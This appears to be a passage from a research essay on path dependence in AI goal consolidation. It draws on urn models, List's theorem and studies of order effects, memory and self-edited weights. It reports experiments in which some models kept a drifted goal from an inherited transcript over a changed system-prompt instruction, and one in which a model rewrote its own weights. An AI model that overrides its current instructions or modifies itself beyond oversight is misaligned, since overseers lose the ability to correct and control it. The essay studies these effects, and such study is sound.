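The test of moral principles gives a more direct reason for doubt. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce their models' choices exactly, and found one for only 13 of the 60 sets. This is a strict requirement. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, at least 80% of the rankings in the mixture must place A above B and B above C. A model that picks A over C only 70% of the time fails the test, even though its usual choices fit the ranking A, B, C. A mixture that fails can still predict choices better than a single ranking does, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But the result suggests that something besides switching between consistent rankings affects the answers.

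Models may have several rankings because they learn from text by millions of authors with different values. *Incoherent Values?* compared a series of increasingly good outcomes, such as ever greater human happiness, with a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator's life. Improving an outcome should never make a model less likely to choose it. The base version of GLM-4.5 met this condition about 10% of the time, while the version with further training met it 71 to 80% of the time. The paper's interpretation is that a base model combines many possible personas and later training selects among them. Unsettled preferences may thus become more settled at the next stage of development without the model working through its conflicts one by one.

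### Three readings of an order effect

Premise 2 is that a model's dispositions do not determine a single way to resolve its value conflicts. An order effect could be any of three things, and whether it supports this premise depends on which one it is.

An order effect may be a response artefact, where the order changes how the model reports a judgment but not the judgment itself. Huang's yes/no bias is the clearest case, and Kang found signs of a similar problem in an experiment that kept the first answers in the conversation. In 17 of 18 pairs of directly worded questions, the model was almost certain of its answers, and changing which label stood for "yes" altered several of the results. Such an artefact supports premise 2 only in the trivial sense that it shows answers vary.

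The model may instead be copying a pattern. It may repeat a word, keep a character consistent, or give contrasting answers because similar texts usually do. In the 0.6-billion-weight model that Armstrong studied, the first answer shifted the second in the same direction in every pair, which is close to plain repetition. Repetition can be hard to recognise from answers alone. In human surveys, the chance that two answers disagree is about the same whichever question comes first, a regularity that some researchers explain with the mathematics of quantum theory. Kang proves that the repetition formula given earlier produces this regularity exactly. The two answers can disagree only when the respondent does not repeat the first. The chance of disagreement is therefore (1 − *r*) times the chance that two independent answers would differ, which is the same in both orders.

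Copying supports only the weaker sense of premise 2, which concerns a model's immediate answers. The argument needs the stronger sense, which requires the third reading, unsettled preference. A preference may be unsettled because two options are almost equally good by the model's own standards. Order may then decide between them, but the model loses little either way. Path dependence would matter far more if a model switched between sharply opposed rankings, because an early choice could then commit it to very different values. There is less direct evidence for this kind of switching.

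The readings can be true together, and on present evidence they probably are. Armstrong found that the shared direction accounted for about 94% of the coupling on average, whether or not the model was nearly certain of its second answer. The process behind carryover therefore does not seem to depend on unsettled preferences, but whether the push is enough to reverse a verdict does. A reversed verdict is some evidence that the model's preference was weak at that moment, but a model with one settled ranking and a few close calls would also produce reversals. Order effects are therefore likely even in a model whose values would lead to a single end state, so 0.85 is more realistic than 0.3 in the Bayesian example.

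## Order dependence that fades and order dependence that lasts

An earlier answer can change the next one without changing where a process ends up. Whether the influence of early steps fades depends on features of the process that a single pair of questions does not reveal. A few simple mathematical models show which features matter.

### Outcomes and equilibria

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, separates two ways history can matter. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution, meaning how often each outcome occurs over time, depends on what happened before. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the other way round. Page's example of outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence is elections in early Stuart England, where men took turns in office. Who won next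 depended on who had just held the seat, but over time each eligible man held it about equally often.

In these terms, premise 1 of the argument about AI goals is an observation of outcome dependence, while premise 5 is a prediction of equilibrium dependence. Page describes confusing the two as a common misunderstanding of path dependence.

The Ergodic Theorem makes equilibrium dependence harder to establish. Suppose that a process has a finite number of states, that the rules for moving between them never change, and that it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Then it has only one long-run distribution, whatever its history. History can therefore matter in the long run only if at least one of these assumptions is false. A self-modifying agent might well violate them, for example by rewriting the rules it uses to settle later conflicts, but carryover in a model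 with fixed weights is not evidence that it would.

### Two processes that agree at the second step

Suppose an agent faces the same conflict between candour and kindness again and again. Each time, it favours the same value as the time before with probability 0.9, and otherwise switches. If *p* is the probability that it favours candour this time, the probability for next time is

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

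If one agent starts by favouring candour (*p* = 1) and another by favouring kindness (*p* = 0), each step multiplies the gap between their probabilities by 0.8. After *n* steps the gap is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.11 after 10 steps and 0.01 after 20. By then both agents favour candour about half the time, regardless of where they started.

A Pólya urn behaves differently. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and at each step someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls out of three. The next draw raises the red share to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or lowers it to 2/4 with probability 1/3, so the expected share is

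2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3.

The expected share of red stays the same at every later step, so the expected final share is 2/3 after a red first draw and 1/3 after a blue one.

According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the red share in an urn that starts with one ball of each colour converges to a limit that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A red first draw makes the limit more likely to be above one half, but only with probability 3/4, so the first draw alone does not fix the result. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) plots five simulated urns over 1,000 steps. The first few draws largely determine the share at which each urn settles.

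The table shows how much the first outcome changes the probability of a later one. It includes a second agent, which repeats its last verdict with probability 2/3 instead of 0.9.

| Steps after the first outcome | Agent that repeats with probability 0.9 | Agent that repeats with probability 2/3 | Pólya urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
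| 10 | 0.11 | below 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.33 |

After one step, the agent that repeats with probability 0.9 shows a far larger effect than the urn, but its effect fades while the urn's lasts. The agent that repeats with probability 2/3 matches the urn exactly after one step and differs only afterward. An experiment that measures a single later answer, as Armstrong's did, therefore cannot be used to distinguish fading influence from lasting influence, however large the shift or however many question pairs it includes. Longer conversations would help, but a slow fade could still go unnoticed. If an agent repeated itself with probability 0.999, the gap would take about 350 steps to halve.

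Early draws have a lasting influence on the urn, but their order does not. Drawing red then blue leaves two balls of each colour, as does drawing blue then red. Page calls this "phat dependence" ("phat" is an anagram of "path") because it matters which outcomes occurred but not in what order. Similarly, an agent that only kept a tally of its verdicts would end up with the same tally whatever order the verdicts came in.

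Order itself can have a lasting effect if early steps count for more than later ones. In a variant that Page calls the Burden of History Process, past draws keep adding balls and the earliest add the most. The first draw determines the colour of about half of all the balls added, and the second determines about a quarter. The red share therefore ends up between about 1/2 and 3/4 if red comes first and blue second, but between about 1/4 and 1/2 if the order is reversed.

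### Earlier decisions as commitments

Early steps can also count for more because an agent treats them as commitments. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) describes an agent that considers logically connected propositions one at a time. The agent has an initial disposition on each proposition, the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. It follows this disposition unless the propositions it has already accepted imply a different verdict, in which case it adopts that one. List calls this rule priority to the past.

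Take the editor with a friend's bad manuscript, and three propositions:

- *p*: Friends owe each other candour.
- If *p* then *q*: If friends owe each other candour, the editor should say that the manuscript is bad.
- *q*: The editor should say that the manuscript is bad.

The editor is inclined to accept the first two and reject *q*. Any two of these inclinations are compatible, but all three are not. If *q* comes up last, the editor has already accepted two propositions that imply it, and must accept it too. If the conditional comes up last, the editor has accepted *p* and rejected *q*, and must decide that candour does not require saying so in this case. If *p* comes up last, the editor must deny that friends owe each other candour. As in the A, B, C cycle, the editor gives up whichever inclination comes up last.

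The conflict may be harder to spot when it involves more propositions. In one of List's examples, a person is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. The same person is also inclined to believe that national service reduces youth crime, that this would justify it, and that it is justifiable. If they start with freedom and make only valid inferences, they end up rejecting national service and the idea that reducing crime would justify it. If they start with crime, equally valid inferences lead them to accept national service and deny that young people should have that freedom.

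List proves that two orders can lead to contradictory verdicts if and only if the initial dispositions are inconsistent. If the dispositions are consistent but incomplete, order may still affect whether the agent reaches a verdict on some proposition.

This theorem comes closest to formally linking unsettled values to order-dependent goals. To use it, a defender of the argument would need to show that the agent's dispositions are inconsistent and that it gives priority to the past. Carryover experiments do not directly show either. Dispositions in List's sense are verdicts on propositions considered alone, so the nearest equivalent for a language model is its answers in separate contexts. A model could give perfectly consistent answers in separate contexts and still show carryover when the questions share a context.

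Priority to the past makes sense for a court that follows precedent, or for a government that would lose credibility by breaking a commitment. An agent could instead follow what List calls priority to the present, accepting the new inclination and revising something it accepted earlier. But if the editor did this and kept returning to the same three propositions, it would never reach an end state, because each return to a discarded inclination would restore it and displace another.

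Even when an agent has inconsistent dispositions and gives priority to the past, something must cause it to take one order rather than another. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) makes this point using an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 and chose between a vaccination programme certain to save 200 and a gamble. When the wording described lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When it described deaths, 78% of another group chose the gamble. Gold and List suggest that each wording brings different considerations to mind first, and that these settle the choice before any opposing ones come up. If every wording led people to consider the same things in the same order, their inconsistent dispositions would not produce a framing effect. Likewise, showing that an agent's goals could depend on order does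 not show that differences in order will actually arise.

### Chains of learners that return to their priors

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a process in which the influence of early steps fades. A learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and then speaks that language to the next learner, who does the same. Each learner starts with a prior probability for every language and uses Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities after hearing the sentences. The learner then chooses a language at random according to the updated (posterior) probabilities.

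Griffiths and Kalish prove that, in general, the chance that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. This happens because the first data affect the next few learners, while the prior affects every learner.

In one of their examples, two languages, A and B, give the same response to half of all objects. Each learner hears a response to a single object, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the prior favours A by 60% to 40%. Each new learner reduces the influence of the first speaker's language to about 40% of what it was. After five learners, the chance of speaking A is close to 60% whichever language the chain started with, and the starting language changes it by only about one percentage point.

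If each learner picks the most probable language instead of sampling, the first language's long-run share rises to about 95% with the same figures, but the effect of the starting point still fades. How a learner turns its beliefs into a choice can therefore greatly change the long-run result without making it depend on the starting point.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains like these with GPT-4, keeping its weights fixed. In one task, GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein affected a gene, and the researchers used each estimate to generate the data for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps, starting from four different pairs of causal strengths, and the estimates reached a stable distribution by the seventh or eighth step. This is direct evidence that the influence of a starting point can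 fade over a sequence of language-model judgments, though these judgments were about causes rather than values. The theory also assumes that the model samples its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines how to tell whether a model does this or responds more deterministically.

The influence of the starting point does not always fade, even among such learners. If the two languages disagreed about every object and speakers never made errors, each learner would adopt the previous speaker's language, and the first speaker's language would last forever. Each language would then be what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state the chain never leaves.

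A set of goals at which an agent stops for good is also a sink. If there is only one sink and the agent can always reach it, the order of the agent's conflicts can affect how long it takes to get there but not where it ends up. If there are several, early steps may affect which one it reaches. Stopping can also preserve an influence that would otherwise have faded. If the agent that repeats itself with probability 0.9 stopped after ten steps and kept whichever value it then favoured, the gap of 0.11 would become permanent.

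### Retention, reinforcement and refusal to reopen

Order dependence that would otherwise fade can last only if the agent retains its earlier verdicts or their effects, because a step that leaves no trace cannot affect anything later. If the agent does retain them, it may be enough that the verdicts reinforce themselves or that the agent refuses to reopen them.

Suppose a learner is unsure how strongly it leans toward candour. It starts by treating every lean from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and uses its past verdicts as evidence. After one verdict for candour, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 2/3 that the next will be for candour too. If the learner can see only its latest verdict, it behaves like the agent in the table that repeats with probability 2/3, and the first verdict's influence soon disappears. If it can see its whole record, it behaves exactly like the Pólya urn. The second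 verdict has the same probabilities in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much the learner remembers.

Memory can also be partial, as in *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020), where each added ball leaves the urn after a fixed number of steps. *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviours of autocorrelation function* (2021) reports that a single urn of this kind has a stable long-run distribution, though past draws matter for longer as its memory grows.

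Both models leave the original balls in place. Page describes an urn that loses its oldest ball at every step, including the original balls, and eventually contains only one colour. Discarding old steps therefore does not make their influence fade unless something also keeps pulling the process back. Fixed weights could do this for a language model, but an agent that changed its own weights might lose that pull.

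Under reinforcement, a verdict makes similar verdicts more likely later. Without it, the effect of early steps may fade. In Page's Balancing Process, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the two colours approach equal shares whatever came first. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* discusses an urn in which each draw adds balls of both colours, and its shares also approach one half. Armstrong found that a language model's first answer sometimes pushes its second the opposite way, so carryover in language models is not always reinforcing.

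Reinforcement doesn't guarantee that history will matter, either. Page gives the example of petrol, steam and electric cars, which all became cheaper or more convenient as more people used them. Electric cars sold better at first, but petrol cars benefited so much more from growth that Page thinks they would have won in almost any rerun of history. One of an agent's values might have a similar advantage and win regardless of order.

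If an agent refuses to reopen earlier decisions, an early step can be decisive without any reinforcement. In Page's Founder Process, the first draw removes the other colour from the urn, so every later draw must match it. List's agent is similarly constrained when a proposition it has accepted rules out a later one. Page argues that history dependence would be rare without some irreversibility, because a decision-maker could undo the past and choose the best set of options afresh.

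Page also proves that if there is always a single best set, a rule that selects it at every stage cannot depend on history. That assumption fails for the A, B, C cycle, where three rankings tie, so order could still decide among them.

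## Persistence: what a new context erases and what memory keeps

Carryover does not survive a reset, which is the simplest objection to treating it as evidence about long-run goals. An agent that consolidates its goals has to resolve conflicts between them in a way that lasts. An influence that disappears when a new conversation starts cannot shape goals that outlast the conversation.

This objection applies however large the effect is. Suppose a model with fixed weights has a thousand conversations, each starting from the same blank context. Its answers in the last one do not depend on the content or order of the other 999. In terms of the Pólya urn, each reset restores the original two balls, so the draws can never build up a lasting majority.

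The objection is right for a model that has only fixed weights and a fresh context. An agent could try to consolidate its goals entirely within one very long context, but the result would disappear with that context unless something stored it. The analogy therefore holds only if the agent has persistent state that keeps some trace of the order in which it met its conflicts.

### How an order effect could outlive a reset

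Suppose an agent faces a choice between candour and kindness, and the order of the earlier questions changes the probability that it favours candour by *s*. Whatever it decides, it stores a note of its verdict with probability *w*. In a later conversation, a note in favour of candour makes a candid verdict more likely than a note in favour of kindness would, by *b*. The order of questions in the first conversation then changes the probability of a candid verdict in the later one by

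*s* × *w* × *b*.

If *s* is 0.2 and the other two factors are 0.5, the product is 0.05, or five percentage points. If the agent stores nothing, *w* is zero and so is the product, which is the simplest form of the objection.

Over later conversations, the effect tends to fade if the agent reads only its newest note, but it may last if the agent keeps all its notes and they reinforce one another.

Four kinds of persistent state could carry the influence:

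| Route | What survives the reset | Who usually chooses it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained transcript | The earlier conversation, word for word | The user, or the program that sends the text to the model | Leave it out of the next context |
| Memory notes | Facts, summaries and lessons from earlier conversations | The agent or its memory software | Delete or correct the notes, and any summaries based on them |
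| Self-written instructions | Standing text about how the agent should behave | The agent, if it has permission to edit the text | Restore the old text, and check the notes made in the meantime |
| Weights | Any change made to them | Usually the developer, through training | Restore a saved copy, which also discards every later change |

### Transcripts and inherited history

If the transcript is saved, reopening a conversation after a month gives the model the same input as continuing it immediately, so any carryover returns in full. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, treats this kind of storage as the most basic because it preserves each episode with minimal change.

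A long transcript can shift a model's answers considerably. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' positions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%.

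Even when nobody argued with them, six models changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their positions on political questions after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words. They generally moved toward the side the text took. The shift from conservative texts tended to grow as the model read more, while the shift from progressive texts usually came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

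The shifts were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%, when the models researched a topic on the web. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. If so, an agent that stores only a summary of a text may be influenced less than one that keeps the original. But in a small follow-up test on conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 77% of its positions after reading only the ten sentences most relevant to each question, compared with 90% after reading the full texts.

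Geng and colleagues measured these shifts immediately afterwards and leave open how long they last. If a model's weights are fixed, a shift can last only as long as the text that caused it, or something derived from that text, keeps appearing in the context. They also did not vary the order of the material, so their results show that the history matters but not whether its order does.

A transcript can also pass an influence from one model to another. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker OpenAI model, drifted from its goal. The newer models kept to theirs for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

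Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason before answering were more resistant, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the goal was supposed to change partway through, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

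In another of their tests, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions, but left the model's own transcript in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude did much better when it could reason first. In some models, therefore, a record of past behaviour can outweigh a current instruction.

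Some of this persistence consisted of inherited shares that several models did not sell in the harder version, even though they put new money into the right companies. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the instructions covered the whole budget, but it may not mean that the models were still pursuing the old goal. Persistence also depended on the setting. Most of the newer models recovered from a drifted transcript when the task was to order patients in a simulated emergency room. In both settings the goals came from the system prompt, so the experiments tested how firmly a model follows an assignment rather than how it resolves a conflict between its own values.

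### Notes that outlive their circumstances

Notes are more selective than transcripts, so more depends on who writes them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a move away from fixed rules for storing and retrieving information. In newer systems the agent may decide when to add, update or delete an entry, sometimes after training that rewards useful choices. It may also replace a detailed record with a summary and later summarise that summary, which Lam and colleagues warn can gradually distort the content.

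Summarising could turn a passing order effect into something more like a commitment. An agent might choose candour over kindness just after answering a question about the harm done by lies. If it saves only a note that candour comes before kindness, it will later have no way to tell that the previous question influenced the choice.

Users' preferences stored in memory can also affect unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, then a professional task to which those habits were irrelevant. In one case, the user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. A model affected by the memory might choose a quick check of the data when the task needed a comprehensive one.

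The researchers measured the share of critical settings that were worse than those the same model chose without memories. With memories that reflected a bias such as impatience or thrift, that share was 0.38 to 0.83, depending on the model. With neutral memories of similar length and detail, it was 0.05 to 0.12, so the content of the memories made the difference, not just the presence of extra text.

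These figures describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as strong as possible. Some of the memories also shared words with the options in the task. When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that lacked the shared words, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate only from 0.50 to 0.33.

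The effect also persisted when three widely used memory programs selected what to store and retrieve. These programs often dropped the personal context of a preference and recorded it as a general instruction, so a preference about novels could become a rule about everything. In the formula, *b* can be large, and the way a program writes notes can make it larger. But the preferences belonged to the user, whom the agent was supposed to serve. The study does not show that an agent would treat a note about its own past verdict the same way.

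Correcting a note may not fully undo it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, a 2026 paper, describes a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash always had the evidence it needed but still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. In 16 of those cases, AI judges from two model families agreed that it had failed to keep up with a change in the facts, though human judges tended to find fewer such failures. Deleting a note may also leave its content in memory if a later summary repeats it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a score for how much deleted information can still be recovered from an agent's memory.

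### Restoring an agent's self-description

Some agents can edit their own standing instructions. One sentence in those instructions can affect every later conversation, but a person can easily read the text, compare versions and restore an old one. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an old version is enough to undo the edit's effects.

Under its original description, the agent had to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with one that favoured short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then had a series of conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided which conversations to store. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

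A second model scored the agent's responses to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The original agent scored 2.0. With the edited description it scored 7.0, both with and without memories. After Tallam restored the original description, it scored 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the change in behaviour survived, even though the agent's description of itself was back to normal. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, on five tasks, with another OpenAI model as the judge.

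To test for an effect of order, the experiment also needed an agent that kept the careful description throughout, but none of Tallam's four conditions included one. Such an agent might have stored the same user preferences and become just as decisive. In that case, the 68% would reflect what the users wanted, and the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect of its own. The experiment shows that notes can outweigh a restored description, but not that the earlier description affected what went into the notes.

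Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and no AI judge. One measure was how much each response differed in meaning from the original agent's response to the same task. On average, the restored agents' responses differed about 80% as much as those of agents that still had the edited description and the memories.

That figure may not be a replication, because the memories in the pilot were 50 general technical questions and answers, written in advance. They were the same whichever description the agent had, so they could not contain any trace of the edit. The distance may show only that adding 50 unrelated items to a context changes the responses. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting influence from this general sensitivity to context.

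A larger factorial study, which Tallam had planned but not yet run, adds a condition that restores the description and clears the memory. The agent then returns to baseline by construction, because the model receives exactly the same input as if nothing had been changed, so any difference in its responses could only be random variation. To detect the influence of memory, Tallam plans to compare this agent with one that has the same description but keeps its notes.

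The original objection still partly applies to an agent with fixed weights, because its history can affect it only through its stored text and what it has changed in the outside world, such as a portfolio of shares. Someone who could undo the changes to both would have the original agent back, however many conflicts it had settled.

### Changing the weights

Clearing the stored text would not restore an agent whose weights had changed. Weights usually change through training, and training a model on its own judgments is one way earlier verdicts could get into them. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can also edit its own weights directly.

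In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, had access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a way to run modified versions of itself. The model looked for the cause of its failures, wrote short programs to change some of its weights, and tested the results. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, with no further training. The edit increased one setting by the same amount in many of the model's layers. After this change, the model ran out of space less often before finishing an answer.

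An edit like this survives every reset, so if an agent could record a preference for candour this way, it would not need a note in its context to keep it. But Fan and colleagues' experiment concerned accuracy, not values, and the model could use graded answers to identify which edits helped, which it could not do for a conflict between candour and kindness.

Each session also started from the original weights, and any edit the model submitted replaced the previous one, so the edits did not build on one another. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. The order of the sessions mattered only because the last submitted edit was the one in use. If the second session had come last, the final gain would have been 4.0 points instead of 6.6. For an early edit to steer later ones, the model would have to start each session from its modified weights, which Fan and colleagues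 suggest as a next step.

Undoing a single edit is simple if someone has kept the original weights, and Fan and colleagues compare it to reverting a code change. It could be much harder after a long series in which each edited model chose the next edit. Restoring an early copy would discard every later change, while reversing only the first edit would leave the later ones it influenced. Tallam rates changes to weights as harder to observe and reverse than changes to notes, but the ratings are illustrative, not measurements.

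### Whether order affects what an agent keeps

All four routes can carry an influence past a reset. But goal consolidation depends on order only if the order of an agent's conflicts also affects what the agent stores or how it later uses what it stored. The closest evidence comes from agents that remember ordinary tasks.

In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have fixed weights but learn by storing past experience. In a preliminary test, they gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders. One agent had the best average performance in the first order and the worst in the second.

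A more controlled experiment tested eight agents on the same programming problem three times, with five other tasks before the second attempt and five more before the third. Each set of five tasks was likely either to help with the problem or to interfere with it. When an interfering set came first and a helpful one second, seven of the eight agents improved between their second and third attempts. When the helpful set came first, five of the eight lost some of what they had gained.

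The order of experiences clearly affected these agents, but the most recent experience had the most influence. This is closer to order dependence that fades than to the kind that lasts. An agent whose newest notes outweigh its older ones might keep changing its verdicts instead of committing to its first few.

The effect of order may also be modest. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that one memory-managing agent scored about 68% on average on simulated household tasks. Changing the task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8, compared with 1.1 from the model's random sampling. The effect of order was therefore larger than sampling noise but small relative to the average score.

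An agent's early notes about values could be harder to correct than its early notes about code, though none of these studies tested this. A bad programming tip may cause an error that the agent can notice and use to correct its notes, whereas a note that puts candour before kindness may never cause anything the agent recognises as a failure, especially if the agent judges the results by that same note.

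The design of the memory may matter more than the model's sensitivity to order. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, loads only the first part of its notes into each new context. If an agent with this design always added new notes at the end, the later ones would eventually not be loaded. Another agent with the same weights might keep only its 20 newest notes, so it would soon lose its early verdicts. Both agents would show the same carryover within a conversation, yet order could have a lasting effect on the first agent and almost none on the second.

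The evidence for the three links in the formula is therefore uneven. Armstrong's experiments measured something close to *s*, mostly with questions that did not involve values. The studies of transcripts and notes show that *b* can be large, at least for assigned goals, users' preferences and styles of answering. None of them tested whether presenting a value conflict in a different order changes what an agent stores and, through that, its verdict after a reset.

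## Scale: from a few answers to a whole system of values

Storage could preserve an order effect after a reset, but researchers have typically measured these effects on a small scale, testing how a few earlier answers shift one later answer. An agent consolidating its goals might work through its conflicts over thousands of contexts, and would probably be more capable than today's models. Some of those conflicts would involve values that matter far more to it than a question like whether chess is a sport.

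### Longer histories

If each earlier answer pushed later ones a little further, a long history could change a model's answers a lot. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with twelve models from five providers and 84,088 requests. The models answered yes/no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether an online comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question came alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers that Temkit supplied. The answers in each history were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

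Temkit measured each shift as the change in the probability of the history's majority answer, using "no" for the balanced histories. The average shift was −0.054, or *d* = −0.17 (the average divided by the standard deviation of the shifts). This is a small effect, but the model's most common answer to a question changed in 15.3% of cases.

Five turns of history shifted the models about as much as fifty did, and the correlation between the number of turns and the score was −0.001. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five turns, so the effect may level off anywhere from the first turn to the fifth.

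The sign of the effect is confusing because Temkit often describes it as a pull toward the earlier answers, while a negative score under the scoring formula means a move away from them. "No" became about 11 percentage points less likely after mostly "no" answers and about 10 points less likely after balanced answers. "Yes" became about 5 points more likely after mostly "yes" answers. All three kinds of history made "yes" more likely on average, which simple repetition would not produce. The overall figure also averages shifts of opposite sign, so it understates how far individual answers moved.

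*AMEL* mostly varies what the history contains, not its order. In one test, Temkit put five mostly "no" turns at the start, at the end, or throughout a balanced 50-turn history, and the score was between −0.36 and −0.39 each time. But on the same code questions, balanced histories alone shifted the two models in this test by −0.30 and −0.45, so the five skewed turns may have added nothing in any position. In another test, which came closer to a true order effect, three small models judged 21 items in a row, with their own answers as the history. Alternating good and bad items moved the average score 0.116 from its level in fresh contexts, compared with 0.015 when all the good items came first.

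Some effects don't level off so early. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the probability of "yes" kept rising between 5 and 50 turns, by 4 points after mostly "no" answers and 13 after mostly "yes". When Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another over two to ten rounds, the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted early, but their actions kept changing in later rounds.

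Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a model of how drift could stop growing. They define drift at turn *t*, written *D*ₜ, as the gap between a model's predictions for the next words and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. It changes from turn to turn according to

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ.

Here *g*ₜ is the systematic change, which can depend on how far the model has already drifted. The term *η*ₜ is random variation within fixed limits, and *δ*ₜ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If *g*ₜ is positive when drift is low and negative when drift is high, drift tends to settle around a level where the expected change is zero.

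To test this, the researchers had models rewrite a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in a formal tone, while new instructions pushed them toward a casual style and personal anecdotes. The gap fluctuated but did not keep growing. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best-fitting line for the change in drift was 15.5 − 1.05*D*ₜ, which is zero when *D*ₜ is about 14.8. Adding this change to *D*ₜ gives a predicted gap at the next turn of

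15.5 − 0.05*D*ₜ,

so the current gap has almost no influence on the next one. This is evidence against steady accumulation, at least over eight turns. It is weaker evidence that something pulls drift back, because independent random gaps around a fixed level would produce much the same line. A steady distance from GPT-4.1 also does not mean steady values, since a model could stay equally far from GPT-4.1 while moving in a different direction.

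Still, both studies are evidence against predicting long-run change by assuming that each turn adds the same amount. On that assumption, a five-point shift after five turns would become a 50-point shift after 50 turns, but Temkit found almost no growth.

The prediction could be different if the agent stores its results. Suppose a conversation can raise the chance of a candid verdict by at most five percentage points. If every conversation starts from 50%, the chance never exceeds 55%. But if the agent stores the result and starts the next conversation from 55%, ten conversations that push the same way could take it to 100%. Neither study tests this, because their models carried nothing from one conversation to the next. Levelling off also doesn't mean that early steps no longer matter. The share of each colour in a Pólya urn levels off too, and the early draws influence where it settles.

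### More capable models

If order effects shrink as models improve, they may be very small in an agent capable of consolidating its goals. *AMEL* gives this idea some support. The average shift was *d* = −0.34 in GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and −0.17 in the much stronger GPT-5.2. Among Anthropic's models, it was −0.22 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.17 in Claude Opus 4.6, a difference Temkit calls suggestive at most.

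There are exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (−0.27 against −0.18), though Temkit had less data for both. Qwen3 4B shifted in the opposite direction from most other models, and Qwen3.5 4B, also among the smallest, showed no significant shift. The effect Armstrong measured did not decline steadily with size either.

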